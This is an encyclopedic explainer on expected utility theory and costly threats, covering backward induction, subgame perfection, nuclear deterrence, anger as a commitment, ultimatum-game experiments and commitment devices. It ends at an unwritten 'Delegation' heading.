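# Expected utility maximisation and the carrying out of threats

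## What a threat is and how expected utility scores it

A threat is an announcement that the speaker will do something unwelcome unless the listener does what the speaker wants. Kidnappers, trade unions, parents and governments with nuclear weapons all make threats. In philosophy and economics, expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a state.

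Carrying out a threat often hurts the side that made it, and by then the other side has already refused, so the harm achieves nothing. An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility therefore seems to have to back down. If the other side can foresee this, the threat is useless from the start. Yet people do make such threats and sometimes carry them out, and others give in to them. Whether an agent that maximises expected utility could ever carry out such a threat depends on what the agent wants and when it calculates expected utility.

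### Expected utility

The sum needs two kinds of number. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how likely the agent takes something to be. A utility measures how much the agent wants one outcome compared with others. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome the option might have by the probability of that outcome, and add the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

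A maximiser is an agent that picks an option for which this total is highest.

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma considers someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. The year aboard is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so an expected utility maximiser chooses it over staying at home. If the chance that the boat is seaworthy falls below 4/9, staying at home has the higher expected utility, and threats have the same kind of break-even point.

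An agent's utilities come from its preferences, including its preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she would be equally happy with a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery giving a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, as they can for temperature, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

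One agent's utilities therefore cannot be compared with another's. If one person loses 50 units of utility and another loses 5, the first does not necessarily suffer ten times as much, because each person's utilities are on a separate scale.

The numbers also don't have to measure selfish gain. As Thoma notes, expected utility theory doesn't prescribe what an agent's ends should be. A miser and a nurse who cares only about her patients both have utility functions. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, assumes that the agent wants her own life to go as well as possible, but adds that his argument doesn't need this, since she could equally want the world to go well as seen from her perspective. His argument does need the two parties to rank outcomes differently, because otherwise they would have nothing to threaten each other about. If somebody relishes revenge, or would be ashamed to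 go back on her word, her utilities already include that, so carrying out a threat may be no loss to her even if it looks ruinous to a bystander.

### Threats, warnings, promises, bluffs and attacks

The threatener is the agent that makes a threat, and the target is the agent being threatened. The target can comply with the threatener's demand or refuse. The threatener carries out the threat if it performs the threatened act after the target refuses.

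Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, argues that a threat is a move meant to get the target to accept that it is now playing a different game, one in which its preferred choice brings retaliation. The speaker need not state the condition. "Your money or your life" states it almost outright, while "I'm going home", said in a cinema foyer during a quarrel over which film to see, leaves the listeners to work out what they must do to keep the speaker there. But there has to be something they can do, so the same words are only an announcement if the speaker has just remembered that the oven is on.

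Gauthier adds two requirements. The target must stand to lose more from the retaliation than it would gain by ignoring the threat, and the retaliation must be in some way inappropriate for the threatener on prudential, moral or legal grounds. Gauthier considers only the prudential grounds, so retaliating must leave the threatener worse off than not retaliating. A threat of this sort is a costly threat, and these are the threats that cause problems for a maximiser.

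The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, had drawn nearly the same distinction. In his account, the threatener claims that it will do what it "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. One of his examples is a driver who threatens to bump a car that won't yield the right of way, when both drivers know that this would dent both cars. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, says such threats have a built-in implausibility that the threatener has to overcome for the threat to work.

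A warning doesn't have this problem, because the speaker would do the act anyway if the occasion arose. In Schelling's example, a landowner who tells a trespasser she will call the police is giving a warning, because she has every reason to call them and is only informing him of it. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat, at least if she would much rather not face a murder trial.

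Schiller draws the line between warnings and threats differently. For him, a warning informs people about the game they are already in, as when someone shouts that a rope bridge will break, whereas a threat changes the game. He therefore allows that a sadist, who would enjoy the violence, can make a very believable threat. Schelling would call this a warning. Schiller's usage is probably closer to the ordinary one, but Schelling's narrower usage is better here, because if sadists' announcements count as threats, then maximisers obviously carry out some threats and there is no puzzle to explain.

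A promise also tries to change someone's choice, but by offering a benefit, as when a friend offers to buy you a falafel sandwich if you go to the bank for him. For expected utility, the difference that matters is when the person making the promise or threat has to pay. As Schelling points out, a successful promise has to be paid for, while a threat costs its maker something only if the target defies it. Your friend pays for the sandwich once you have done the errand, while the driver pays for the dent only if the other car doesn't move.

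A bluff is a threat that the speaker does not intend to carry out. Schiller's cinema-goer may say that he will go home if his friends buy tickets for the wrong film, while intending to watch it with them. A bluff and a sincere threat can sound the same to the friends, but they differ in what he would do if the friends refused.

An unconditional attack gives its target nothing to refuse, so a child who just hits his brother hasn't threatened him. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* contrasts brute force, which succeeds when it is used, with the power to hurt, which works best when it is held back. So a threat always needs an assurance that the target will be safe if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if he believes he won't be shot for standing still. Schelling makes this point about coercion in general in *The Art of Commitment*.

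Schelling also distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep the target from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make the target do something. If I park across your path, my threat is passive, and you decide whether we collide. If I am already parked there and you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop, while leaving me just enough time to get out of the way. A deterrent threat can therefore stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline. It also tends to need an act that the threatener has already begun and can bear until the pressure works.

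Schelling illustrates how this can go wrong with a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive stays silent. The mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them anything and the captive knows they know it. The captain then puts the knife away.

### The threat game

A single example with fixed numbers lets readers compare the arguments about such cases. In the threat game, the threatener first chooses whether to issue a threat. If it does, the target complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener chooses whether to carry out the threat.

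| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target complies | 10 | −10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener drops the matter | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −5 | −50 |

The numbers fit plain extortion, with zero as an ordinary day and compliance as a payment. They also fit a deterrent threat that Gauthier describes. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The farmer who lives further along it proposes to stop contributing, reasoning that his neighbour will have to maintain the lane regardless. The neighbour replies that in that case she will let it fall into ruin. Here zero stands for the outcome without a threat, in which he stops helping and she does the work alone. She gains if he goes on contributing, he would rather not, and a ruined lane is the worst result for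 both. (Which outcome deserves to be the zero, and so where a threat ends and a hard bargain begins, is itself in dispute, and it matters more once agents can predict each other.)

The target loses 10 for certain by complying. By refusing, it loses 50 if the threatener carries out the threat and nothing otherwise. If q is the probability the target assigns to the threatener carrying out the threat, refusing has an expected utility of −50q, so complying is better when 50q exceeds 10, that is, when q is above 0.2. A credible threat is one that the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry out, and in this game a fairly modest expectation is enough to make complying the better choice.

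The threatener can calculate expected utility before making the threat or after the target refuses. After a refusal, it can no longer get the 10. Carrying out the threat yields −5 and dropping it yields 0, so dropping it is better by 5. This comparison involves no probabilities and doesn't depend on how promising the threat looked earlier.

Before the threat, the prospects are different. Take an agent that will certainly carry out its threat if the target refuses, and let p be the probability that the target complies. Making the threat then has an expected utility of

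10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

which is above zero, the value of making no threat, whenever p is greater than 1/3. At p = 0.2 the threat is a losing proposition, worth −2. At p = 0.5 it is worth 2.5, and at p = 0.9 it is worth 8.5.

The threatener's estimate of the probability that the target will comply is p, while q is the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener will carry out the threat. A target with these payoffs complies once its q passes 0.2. If the target understood the whole situation and knew that the threatener was bound to act, q would be 1, the target would comply, and p would also be 1. The threatener would then collect its 10 without having to carry out the threat. Schelling lists several possibilities that keep p below 1. The threatener may have misjudged what the target cares about, the message may not get through, or the target may have already committed itself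 to refusing or be unable to comply.

Schelling derives both thresholds in a general form that measures each side's payoffs only against its own, so neither depends on comparing the two parties' suffering. Let the threatener's gain from compliance be 1, and let Y be its loss from carrying out the threat, on the same scale. A threat it is certain to carry out is then worth making if the chance of compliance is above Y/(1 + Y). In the threat game Y is 5/10, so the threshold is 1/3. For the target, let the gain from refusing and going unpunished, compared with complying, be 1, and let X be how much worse punishment is than compliance. The target should comply if the chance of punishment is above 1/(1 + X). In the game that gain is 10 and punishment is 40 worse than compliance, so X is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. Multiplying all of the target's payoffs by a thousand would change neither threshold.

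The threatener's two calculations use the same payoffs and the same rule, and both are correct, but they favour opposite choices. For an agent that faces p = 0.9, the threat has an expected value of 8.5, but one time in ten the target will refuse, and backing down will then be better by 5 than carrying out the threat. If the agent would back down, and the target knows this, then q is 0 and the target refuses, so the threat was never worth 8.5. An equally convincing bluff would be worth more, 10p or 9 in this case, because the bluffer backs down after a refusal and avoids the loss of 5. Gauthier excludes this option by supposing that the target can tell a sincere threat from an empty one.

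Game theorists generally test a plan by subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each step to still be a best reply when its turn comes, so they judge whether to carry out a threat by the calculation made after refusal. Gauthier had for years defended the opposite policy, under which the calculation made before the threat settles whether to carry it out. By 1994 he had given this up for isolated threats, arguing that the threatener learns from a refusal that making the threat was a mistake. He still thought it could be rational to carry out a threat made under a general policy of threatening, provided that the policy was beneficial overall. Both sides accept the same calculations but disagree about which one determines what a maximiser does once the target has refused.

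## The argument that a maximiser will not carry out a costly threat

The case for backing down begins with the last choice in the threat game and works back to the first. It needs five premises.

1. By the threatener's own utilities, carrying out the threat is worse than dropping the matter.
2. The two parties meet only once, and nobody will treat the threatener differently later because of what it does now.
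3. After a refusal, the threatener can still back down.
4. Each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other maximises expected utility.
5. At every choice, the threatener picks the act with the highest expected utility from then on, whatever it planned or announced earlier. (An agent like this is an act-by-act maximiser.)

If the target has refused, the threatener compares −5 for carrying out the threat with 0 for backing down, and backs down. The target can work this out before it chooses, so it expects to lose nothing by refusing and 10 by complying, and it refuses. The threatener can work out at the start that the target would refuse, so it expects 0 whether or not it makes the threat, and gains nothing by making it. Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction.

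The threatener's choice after a refusal doesn't depend on what either side knows about the other. It would back down even if the target had refused out of ignorance. Knowledge does matter for the target's choice, but the target doesn't need to be certain. Its threshold for complying is a 20% chance of punishment, so it will refuse if it is 90% sure that the threatener would back down. Rosenthal, a game theorist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued in the early 1980s that players should treat every finite game in which everyone sees every move as if they were deciding alone, by assigning a probability to each later choice and working backwards.

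Critics of backward induction usually have longer games in mind. If a hundred moves remain and a player makes one that no maximiser would make, the other player has reason to doubt that it is facing a maximiser, and its forecast of the remaining moves becomes less reliable. The threat game is too short for this to matter much, because the threatener moves last and only has to compare two of its own payoffs, whatever it now thinks of the target.

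### Nash equilibrium

Before the 1960s, game theorists had no standard way to rule out threats that nobody would carry out. Their main tool was the Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a complete plan for every choice a player might face, including choices that may never come up. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own. Mäler, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, adds that the players must have correct expectations of each other's strategies.

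In the threat game, the plans lead to these payoffs, with the threatener's first:

| Threatener's plan | Target would comply | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten, and carry out the threat after a refusal | 10, −10 | −5, −50 |
| Threaten, and drop the matter after a refusal | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Make no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In one pair of plans, the threatener plans to threaten and to carry out the threat if refused, and the target plans to comply. The threatener gets 10, the most it can get in this game. If the target switched to refusing, its payoff would fall from −10 to −50. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone, so this successful extortion is a Nash equilibrium, even though the threatener would never follow through on its plan if the target refused.

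The plan to carry out the threat passes the test because the target complies, so the threatener never has to act on the plan and loses nothing by having it. A plan to toss a coin after a refusal and carry out the threat only on heads would also pass, because the target would expect −25 from refusing and would still comply.

The game also has Nash equilibria in which the target would refuse and both sides end up with 0. In one of them, the threatener would drop the threat if the target refused. So Nash equilibrium alone doesn't settle whether the extortion works. It does rule out the target giving in to a threat that it correctly expects the threatener to drop, because the target could save 10 by refusing.

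Economists often meet the problem in markets. In the encyclopedia entry *Subgame Perfection*, a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the firm already there can fight or accommodate it. In one Nash equilibrium the newcomer stays out because it expects a fight. But the established firm would rather accommodate a rival that had actually entered. (Selten's chain-store paradox concerns what happens when such a firm faces a series of newcomers.)

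### Subgame perfection

In 1965 the German economist Selten introduced a stricter test, subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of a game that starts at some choice and contains everything that could follow, so that the players could treat it as a game of its own. The threat game has three subgames: the whole game, the part that starts when the target has heard the threat, and the part that starts when the target has refused. *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (Selten 1994) defines an equilibrium as subgame perfect if it induces an equilibrium on every subgame.

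After a refusal, only the threatener has a choice. It gets −5 if it carries out the threat and 0 if it doesn't, so the only equilibrium of this last subgame is not to carry it out. This rules out the extortion equilibrium. In the preceding subgame, the target therefore refuses. The threatener's first move can be either to threaten or to keep quiet, since both give it 0.

Selten gave this definition in a long German article about firms competing for customers who are slow to react. He later wrote in an autobiographical note, quoted by Econlib, that he had not suspected people would cite the article almost exclusively for the definition.

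In his 1975 paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he pointed out that nobody can detect subgame perfection in a table of strategies and payoffs like the one above. The table leaves out the order of the moves, so it doesn't show that the threatener chooses again after hearing the refusal. He also proposed a stricter test, which allows for a small chance that players make mistakes. Suppose a target that means to comply refuses by accident one time in a hundred. A threatener that would then carry out the threat has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 9.85, and one that would drop it has an expected payoff of 9.9. Planning to back down is better whenever there is any chance of refusal.

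For this work Selten treated each player as a team of separate agents, one for each choice, who share the same payoffs. One agent makes the threat and another decides whether to carry it out, and the second has no reason to honour what the first announced. Treating players this way is mathematically convenient, but it assumes the fifth premise. Anyone who thinks that a rational person can act on a plan because it was a good plan to adopt will object to that assumption.

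Under subgame perfection, a rational agent never carries out a costly one-shot threat against another rational agent, and the target has no reason to believe it. Mäler calls such threats empty and credits Selten with making stronger predictions possible by excluding them. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, applies the same test to nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of an out-of-court settlement. If a trial would cost the plaintiff more than he could expect to win, a defendant who knows this can refuse to settle, at least until the plaintiff finds a way to make going to court worthwhile.

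### What happens without each premise

If the threatener would rather punish a refusal than do nothing, carrying out the threat is its best act. If it expects to make more threats, later compliance may be worth more than the 5 it loses now. If it has destroyed its means of backing down, it has no choice to make after a refusal, and a target that knows this will comply. If the target is unsure of the threatener's payoffs or rationality, it may give in to a threat that the threatener would have dropped. And if the threatener judges an act by the plan it belongs to, it may have to carry out the threat because of the calculation it made before threatening.

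The premise about the threatener's own utilities is harder to check than it looks. In *Deterrence theory*, a survey of research on how states use threats to prevent attacks, Quackenbush (2010) explains that deterrence theorists call an agent rational if it picks the option whose outcome it prefers, however it arrived at its preferences. Emotions and mental limits can shape the preferences without making the choice irrational. Quackenbush thinks it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to prove an act irrational in this sense, and that theorists assume rationality for this reason.

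The argument is nearly immune to counterexamples, because if somebody ruins herself to carry out a threat, a defender can always reply that she must have preferred ruin to backing down. But the argument then predicts nothing about her until somebody establishes what she wants from evidence other than that choice. The threat game avoids this problem only because its payoffs are stipulated.

Laboratory experiments at least fix the money at stake, and people in them often depart from subgame perfection. In the ultimatum game they typically reject unfair offers, though this costs them money. Selten reported something similar for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. When players know that they will repeat the game a fixed number of times, subgame perfection requires them never to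 cooperate, but experienced subjects cooperate until shortly before the end. Because money isn't utility, these results don't refute the argument about maximisers, but they are a good reason not to use it to predict what people will do.

### How far the conclusion reaches

A maximiser can still make threats. In the threat game, a threatener loses nothing by making a threat, even if it is certain that the target will refuse. If there is any chance that the target will misread the situation and comply, bluffing is better than staying silent. The five premises rule out carrying out the threat afterwards, but a maximiser may do even that if one of the premises about the threatener fails.

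Being a maximiser does not protect the target either, because a maximising target that knows the threatener is vindictive will give in. A target that refused on principle might do worse against this threatener, but anyone who knew its character in advance would have less reason to threaten it.

A threat can work even when the side making it would rather give in than fight. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the political scientist Zagare describes a game in which a challenger can make a demand, a defender can concede or resist, and the challenger can answer resistance by fighting or backing down. Both sides consider war the worst outcome. The challenger would therefore back down if it met resistance, so the defender can safely resist, and so the challenger makes no demand. The defender would concede if resisting made war certain, but its threat to resist works because the challenger makes the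 final choice.

Zagare then changes one preference. If the challenger would rather fight than suffer a public defeat, it will hold firm against resistance. The defender foresees this and will concede if challenged. The challenger foresees that too, so it makes its demand. The defender's preferences are the same in both versions, so the outcome depends on more than whether the side issuing a deterrent threat would want to fight.

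### The paradox of mutual deterrence

Backward induction caused the most trouble for theories of nuclear war. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other if attacked, and many strategists believed that these threats kept the peace. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, objects that their theory, which he calls classical deterrence theory, requires the same states to be both rational and irrational. A state considering an attack must be rational enough to weigh the consequences and hold back, but after being attacked it must be irrational enough to retaliate, even though it regards all-out war as the worst possible outcome.

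Quackenbush sets this out in a game with two choices. A challenger either leaves the status quo alone or attacks, and if it attacks, the defender either concedes or defies it. Defiance means war, which both sides rank last. In one Nash equilibrium, the challenger leaves the status quo alone because the defender plans to defy an attack. This equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, for the same reason as the extortion equilibrium in the threat game: after an attack, the defender would do better to concede. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the challenger attacks and the defender concedes.

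Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Rationality and deterrence*, call this conflict between the theory and the requirements of rational choice the paradox of mutual deterrence. They argue that the logic implies the status quo should break down if war gets worse for both sides, whereas classical theorists held that peace becomes safer as war becomes more terrible. The threat game shows part of the reason. If the target's loss from punishment rose from 50 to 5,000, a target that was certain the threatener would back down would still refuse, since 5,000 multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. If the threatener's own loss from carrying out the punishment also rose from 5 to 500, the threatener would have a hundred times as much to gain by backing down.

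The theorists whom Zagare criticises knew about the difficulty. He quotes Bernard Brodie, a founder of nuclear strategy, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy "must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Schelling likewise thought that a reputation for being entirely cool-headed could be a handicap in deterrence. Zagare concludes that they assumed rationality only where it helped their theory. He thinks a theory with this contradiction can support almost any policy, and points out that classical theorists working from the same assumptions have argued both for and against letting Iran have nuclear weapons.

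The charge of inconsistency holds against anyone who accepts all five premises and still expects the threat to deter. It is weaker against Brodie's remark, which concerns what the enemy expects. An attacker that doesn't know the defender's preferences may hold back because retaliation is merely possible, without either side choosing irrationally. If the retaliation would be nuclear, a probability far below the threat game's 0.2 might be enough to deter. The paradox is therefore strongest when each side knows the other's preferences exactly. Zagare's own solution also starts from preferences, dropping the assumption that every state ranks war last. Some states would then rather fight than concede, and their threats are credible because carrying them out would be rational.

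## Preferences and commitment devices that make carrying out the threat the best act

In the threat game, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener 5 worse off than backing down. That changes if the threatener values punishing refusals for its own sake. Suppose it still loses 5 in money or injury by punishing, but gets satisfaction worth 8. Carrying out the threat then yields 3 and dropping it yields 0, so a maximiser carries it out, and a target that knows this complies. The same result follows whenever the satisfaction is worth more than 5. The backward induction is still valid, but the threatener's payoffs are different, and its threat has become what Schelling calls a warning.

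A threatener without such a taste can get a similar result by changing its situation before it makes the threat, so that backing down becomes impossible or means losing more than 5.

### Perfect deterrence theory

Zagare and Kilgour put preferences at the centre of their alternative to classical deterrence theory, which they call perfect deterrence theory after Selten's perfectness test. As Zagare explains, a threat in this theory is credible if the side making the threat would rather carry it out than back down. It is capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off than complying would. Because the theory doesn't assume that every state ranks war last, a researcher has to find out which states do.

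Their use of "credible" is narrower than the one in the threat game, where credibility depends only on what the target has good reason to expect. A retaliation machine that nobody can switch off gives the target strong reason to expect retaliation, even if its owner would like to switch it off.

A threatener that enjoys punishing can still fail to get compliance. If the target would lose 10 by complying and at most 8 from the punishment for refusing, it refuses and accepts the punishment. Zagare describes the equivalent case for states. The defender would rather fight than concede, so its threat is entirely credible, but the challenger attacks anyway because it would rather fight than accept the status quo. He concludes that deterrence always fails without a capable threat, and that a credible threat doesn't guarantee success.

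### Anger as a guarantee

A preference for punishing others, even at a loss to oneself, can be an advantage if it makes other people more careful. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, the economist Hirshleifer (1984) proposed that emotions can back up commitments that calculation alone would not. The economist Robert Frank developed a similar idea in *Passions Within Reason*. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank thinks anger makes people punish a cheat even when a dispassionate calculation shows that it isn't worth it.

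One of Frank's examples, retold in Prospect, is a farmer who wants to stop his neighbour's cattle from straying into his wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so a neighbour who thinks the farmer coolly weighs costs and benefits can ignore the threat to sue. If the neighbour knows that the farmer has a temper, he has a reason to watch his cattle, and the farmer may never have to sue.

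The person being threatened has to be able to see the threatener's temper. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm person can pretend to be vengeful, but Schelling suspects that truly vengeful people find it easiest to appear so.

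Anger might give punishment a high utility, in which case the angry farmer is still maximising expected utility, or it might override his judgement, so that he sues although he would prefer not to. Frank describes anger as constraining a calculation, which suggests the second reading, but the neighbour sees the same behaviour either way. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game-theoretic model behind Frank's view and ask how much of his theory can survive without it.

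Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, offer a more exact model, in which making a threat can help to produce the anger that carries it out. They define a player's frustration as the gap, if there is one, between the payoff he was expecting and the best he can still get. His utility is then

own payoff − θ × frustration × the other player's payoff

where θ measures how much frustration makes him want to hurt the other player.

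If the threat game's payoffs are sums of money, a threatener that was sure of compliance expected 10. After a refusal it can get 0 at best, so its frustration is 10. Backing down gives it a utility of 0, because both players' payoffs are 0. Carrying out the threat gives it −5 − θ × 10 × (−50), or −5 + 500θ, which is above zero if θ is more than 0.01. A threatener that expected a refusal and planned to back down has no frustration, so it backs down whatever its θ. Whether a threatener carries out its threat can therefore depend on whether it expected the threat to work.

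### The ultimatum game

Much of the evidence that people will pay to punish comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if he rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about his own money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

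An Effective Altruism Foundation research agenda on conflict between AI systems treats rejecting an unfair split in the ultimatum game as equivalent to carrying out a one-shot threat. If the sum is 10 and the offer is 1, the responder loses 1 by rejecting it and the proposer loses 9, but the rejection comes too late to change the offer. The responder usually hasn't announced a threat, though, so the game measures willingness to punish better than it measures the effect of threatening.

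Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, with 21 pairs playing for a few German marks. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and the most common offer was an equal split. When the players came back a week later, the average offer was 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. In later experiments average offers have usually been 40–50%, as Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, and the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero for offers below 20%. Given how responders behave, a proposer makes the most money by offering about 40% or half. Even a purely selfish proposer therefore has reason to be generous, just as a target has reason to comply with a vengeful threatener.

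Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the game in 15 populations on five continents, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and students in the United States. The stake was a day's wage, and the players were anonymous and played only once. Responders said which offers they would reject before they heard the real one. Proposers didn't see these answers before making their offers, so responders could not use them to get a better offer.

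Overall, 56.5% of responders would reject an offer of 10%. Fewer than 15% would do so in five societies, and more than 60% would in four. The most profitable offer for a proposer was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two, so a proposer who had learned the game in one place could badly misjudge what to offer in another.

Revenge doesn't fully explain these results. In six of the 14 non-student populations, responders also became more likely to reject offers as the offers rose from half of the money to all of it. In a related game, two-thirds of bystanders were willing to pay a fifth of their own money to punish someone who had given another player nothing, though nobody had wronged the bystanders themselves.

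Dufwenberg and colleagues tested explicit threats in an experiment with 294 participants. In one version of their game, the first player could share, leaving herself $7 and the second player $13, or grab, leaving herself $17 and him $3. If she grabbed, he could punish her by reducing both payoffs to zero. In half the sessions, he could send her a message beforehand. First players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after other messages. When first players grabbed, second players who had threatened punished 43% of the time, and those who had sent other messages punished 18% of the time.

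That gap fits the anger model, but players chose their own messages, and people already inclined to punish may have been more likely to threaten. The overall rate of punishment was about 30% whether or not messages were possible, though this comparison is also imperfect because messages changed how often second players had anything to punish. The experiment is good evidence that people carry out many costly threats, but weaker evidence that threatening makes them do it.

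### Irrational choices or different utilities

Güth and Kocher think the ultimatum experiments refute the assumption that people always maximise their own money, but not necessarily the assumption that they are rational in a broader sense. Confusion is a poor explanation for the rejections, at least in the study by Henrich and colleagues, who required players to pass test questions first. A responder who knows that rejecting an offer will cost him a tenth of a day's wage, and prefers that to accepting what he sees as an insult, maximises his utility by rejecting it.

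The case is harder when a responder rejects an offer in a rage and wishes the next morning that he had taken the money. Dufwenberg and colleagues allow for this in their model, since a frustrated player may want to do something he would earlier have hoped not to do. Expected utility theory can justify each choice by the preferences he had at the time, but it doesn't determine which preferences he should act on.

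This defence of the responder again raises the problem that a theorist can make any act rational by supposing that the agent preferred it. Without limits on which preferences a theorist may suppose, expected utility theory would be empty.

The usual reply is that a theorist must keep the utilities fixed from one choice to the next. A threatener that values punishment at 8 will punish if it would lose 5 or 7 by doing so, and back down if it would lose 9. If it backs down when the loss is 5 and punishes when the loss is 9, with nothing else changed, no fixed value fits its choices. So a theorist who infers the value from one case can be wrong about the next.

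Some evidence of this kind exists. In the simplest version of the game that Dufwenberg and colleagues used, without messages, second players punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them $1 and 8% when it cost $5. People seem to buy less punishment as its price rises, as they would with most goods. The comparison isn't clean, because the more expensive punishments followed less lopsided grabs, which may have caused less offence. Güth and Kocher also point to researchers who have tested models of fairness on the ultimatum game together with other games. Zagare reports that Quackenbush had to devise measures of states' utilities before he could test perfect deterrence theory, and that his results generally supported the theory. Zagare calls measuring utilities perhaps the most daunting requirement for testing any theory of rational choice.

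The reply does defend theories that specify what agents care about and keep that specification fixed, but it is less useful for predicting what a particular person will do. Güth and Kocher concede that researchers still cannot predict an individual's behaviour in the ultimatum game from his observable characteristics, so someone facing a single extortionist may have little evidence to use except the extortionist's past.

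### Commitment devices

A threatener that does not enjoy punishing can instead bind itself to carry out the threat. Schelling's essay rests on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

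A commitment device is anything that removes the option of backing down or makes it worse for the threatener. The table shows how the main kinds change the choice after a refusal, with a forfeit and a loss of standing both set at 6.

| Device | Carrying out the threat | Backing down |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 |
| No way to retreat | −5 | Impossible |
| A forfeit for backing down | −5 | −6 |
| Standing at stake | −5 | −6 |
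| An agent with a bonus for performing (the agent's own payoffs) | 1 | 0 |
| An automatic mechanism | −5 | Nobody has a choice |

A forfeit of 6 makes carrying out the threat the best act, so a maximiser does it. A forfeit of 4 would leave the threatener worse off than having no forfeit, because the threatener would still back down and would then have to pay. A maximiser never has to pay a forfeit above 5, because it never backs down.

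The threatener decides whether to install the device before the target has chosen. Suppose the target will refuse if there is no device, and will comply with probability 0.9 if there is one. The device then raises the threatener's expected utility from 0 to 8.5 (15p − 5, with p = 0.9), so it is worth installing if the installation itself lowers the threatener's utility by less than 8.5. If the target refuses anyway, the device can no longer influence that choice, and the punishment it forces is a pure loss.

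An act-by-act maximiser can therefore carry out a threat that harms it without breaking its rule. Installing the device was the best act at the time. After a refusal, the threatener either has no choice left or prefers carrying out the threat, at −5, to backing down, at −6. It would break its rule only if it punished when it could still back down without loss.

All this depends on the target finding out about the device in time. If the target doesn't know about it, the target refuses, and the threatener loses 5 for certain. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, mentions the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will respond automatically to a nuclear explosion on its soil, but neglects to tell the Americans.

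#### Removing the way back

Slantchev's standard example of removing the option to retreat is Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships after landing in Mexico so that his soldiers would have to fight. By the same reasoning, an opponent should leave an invader's ships alone. In the *Iliad*, the Trojans keep trying to burn the invading Greeks' ships, but Slantchev points out that success would have trapped the Greeks in a war the Trojans wanted them to abandon.

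Automatic mechanisms also remove the choice, but they can be triggered by something other than a refusal. During the Cold War, American bombers headed towards their targets in a crisis, and a communications failure could have led them to attack. Planners therefore had the crews wait outside Soviet territory and turn back unless explicitly ordered to attack. This made an accident less likely, but it also meant that a person again had to decide whether to attack.

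#### Forfeits

Schelling's example of a forfeit is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

But the third party will collect nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so the seller can offer them a modest sum to cancel the bet. The threat game has the same weakness. After a refusal, whoever holds the forfeit gets nothing if the threatener carries out the threat, while the target would pay a good deal to avoid losing 50. The threatener would also welcome the release. Schelling suggests making bets with so many people that nobody could afford to negotiate with them all. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and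 depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

#### Delegation

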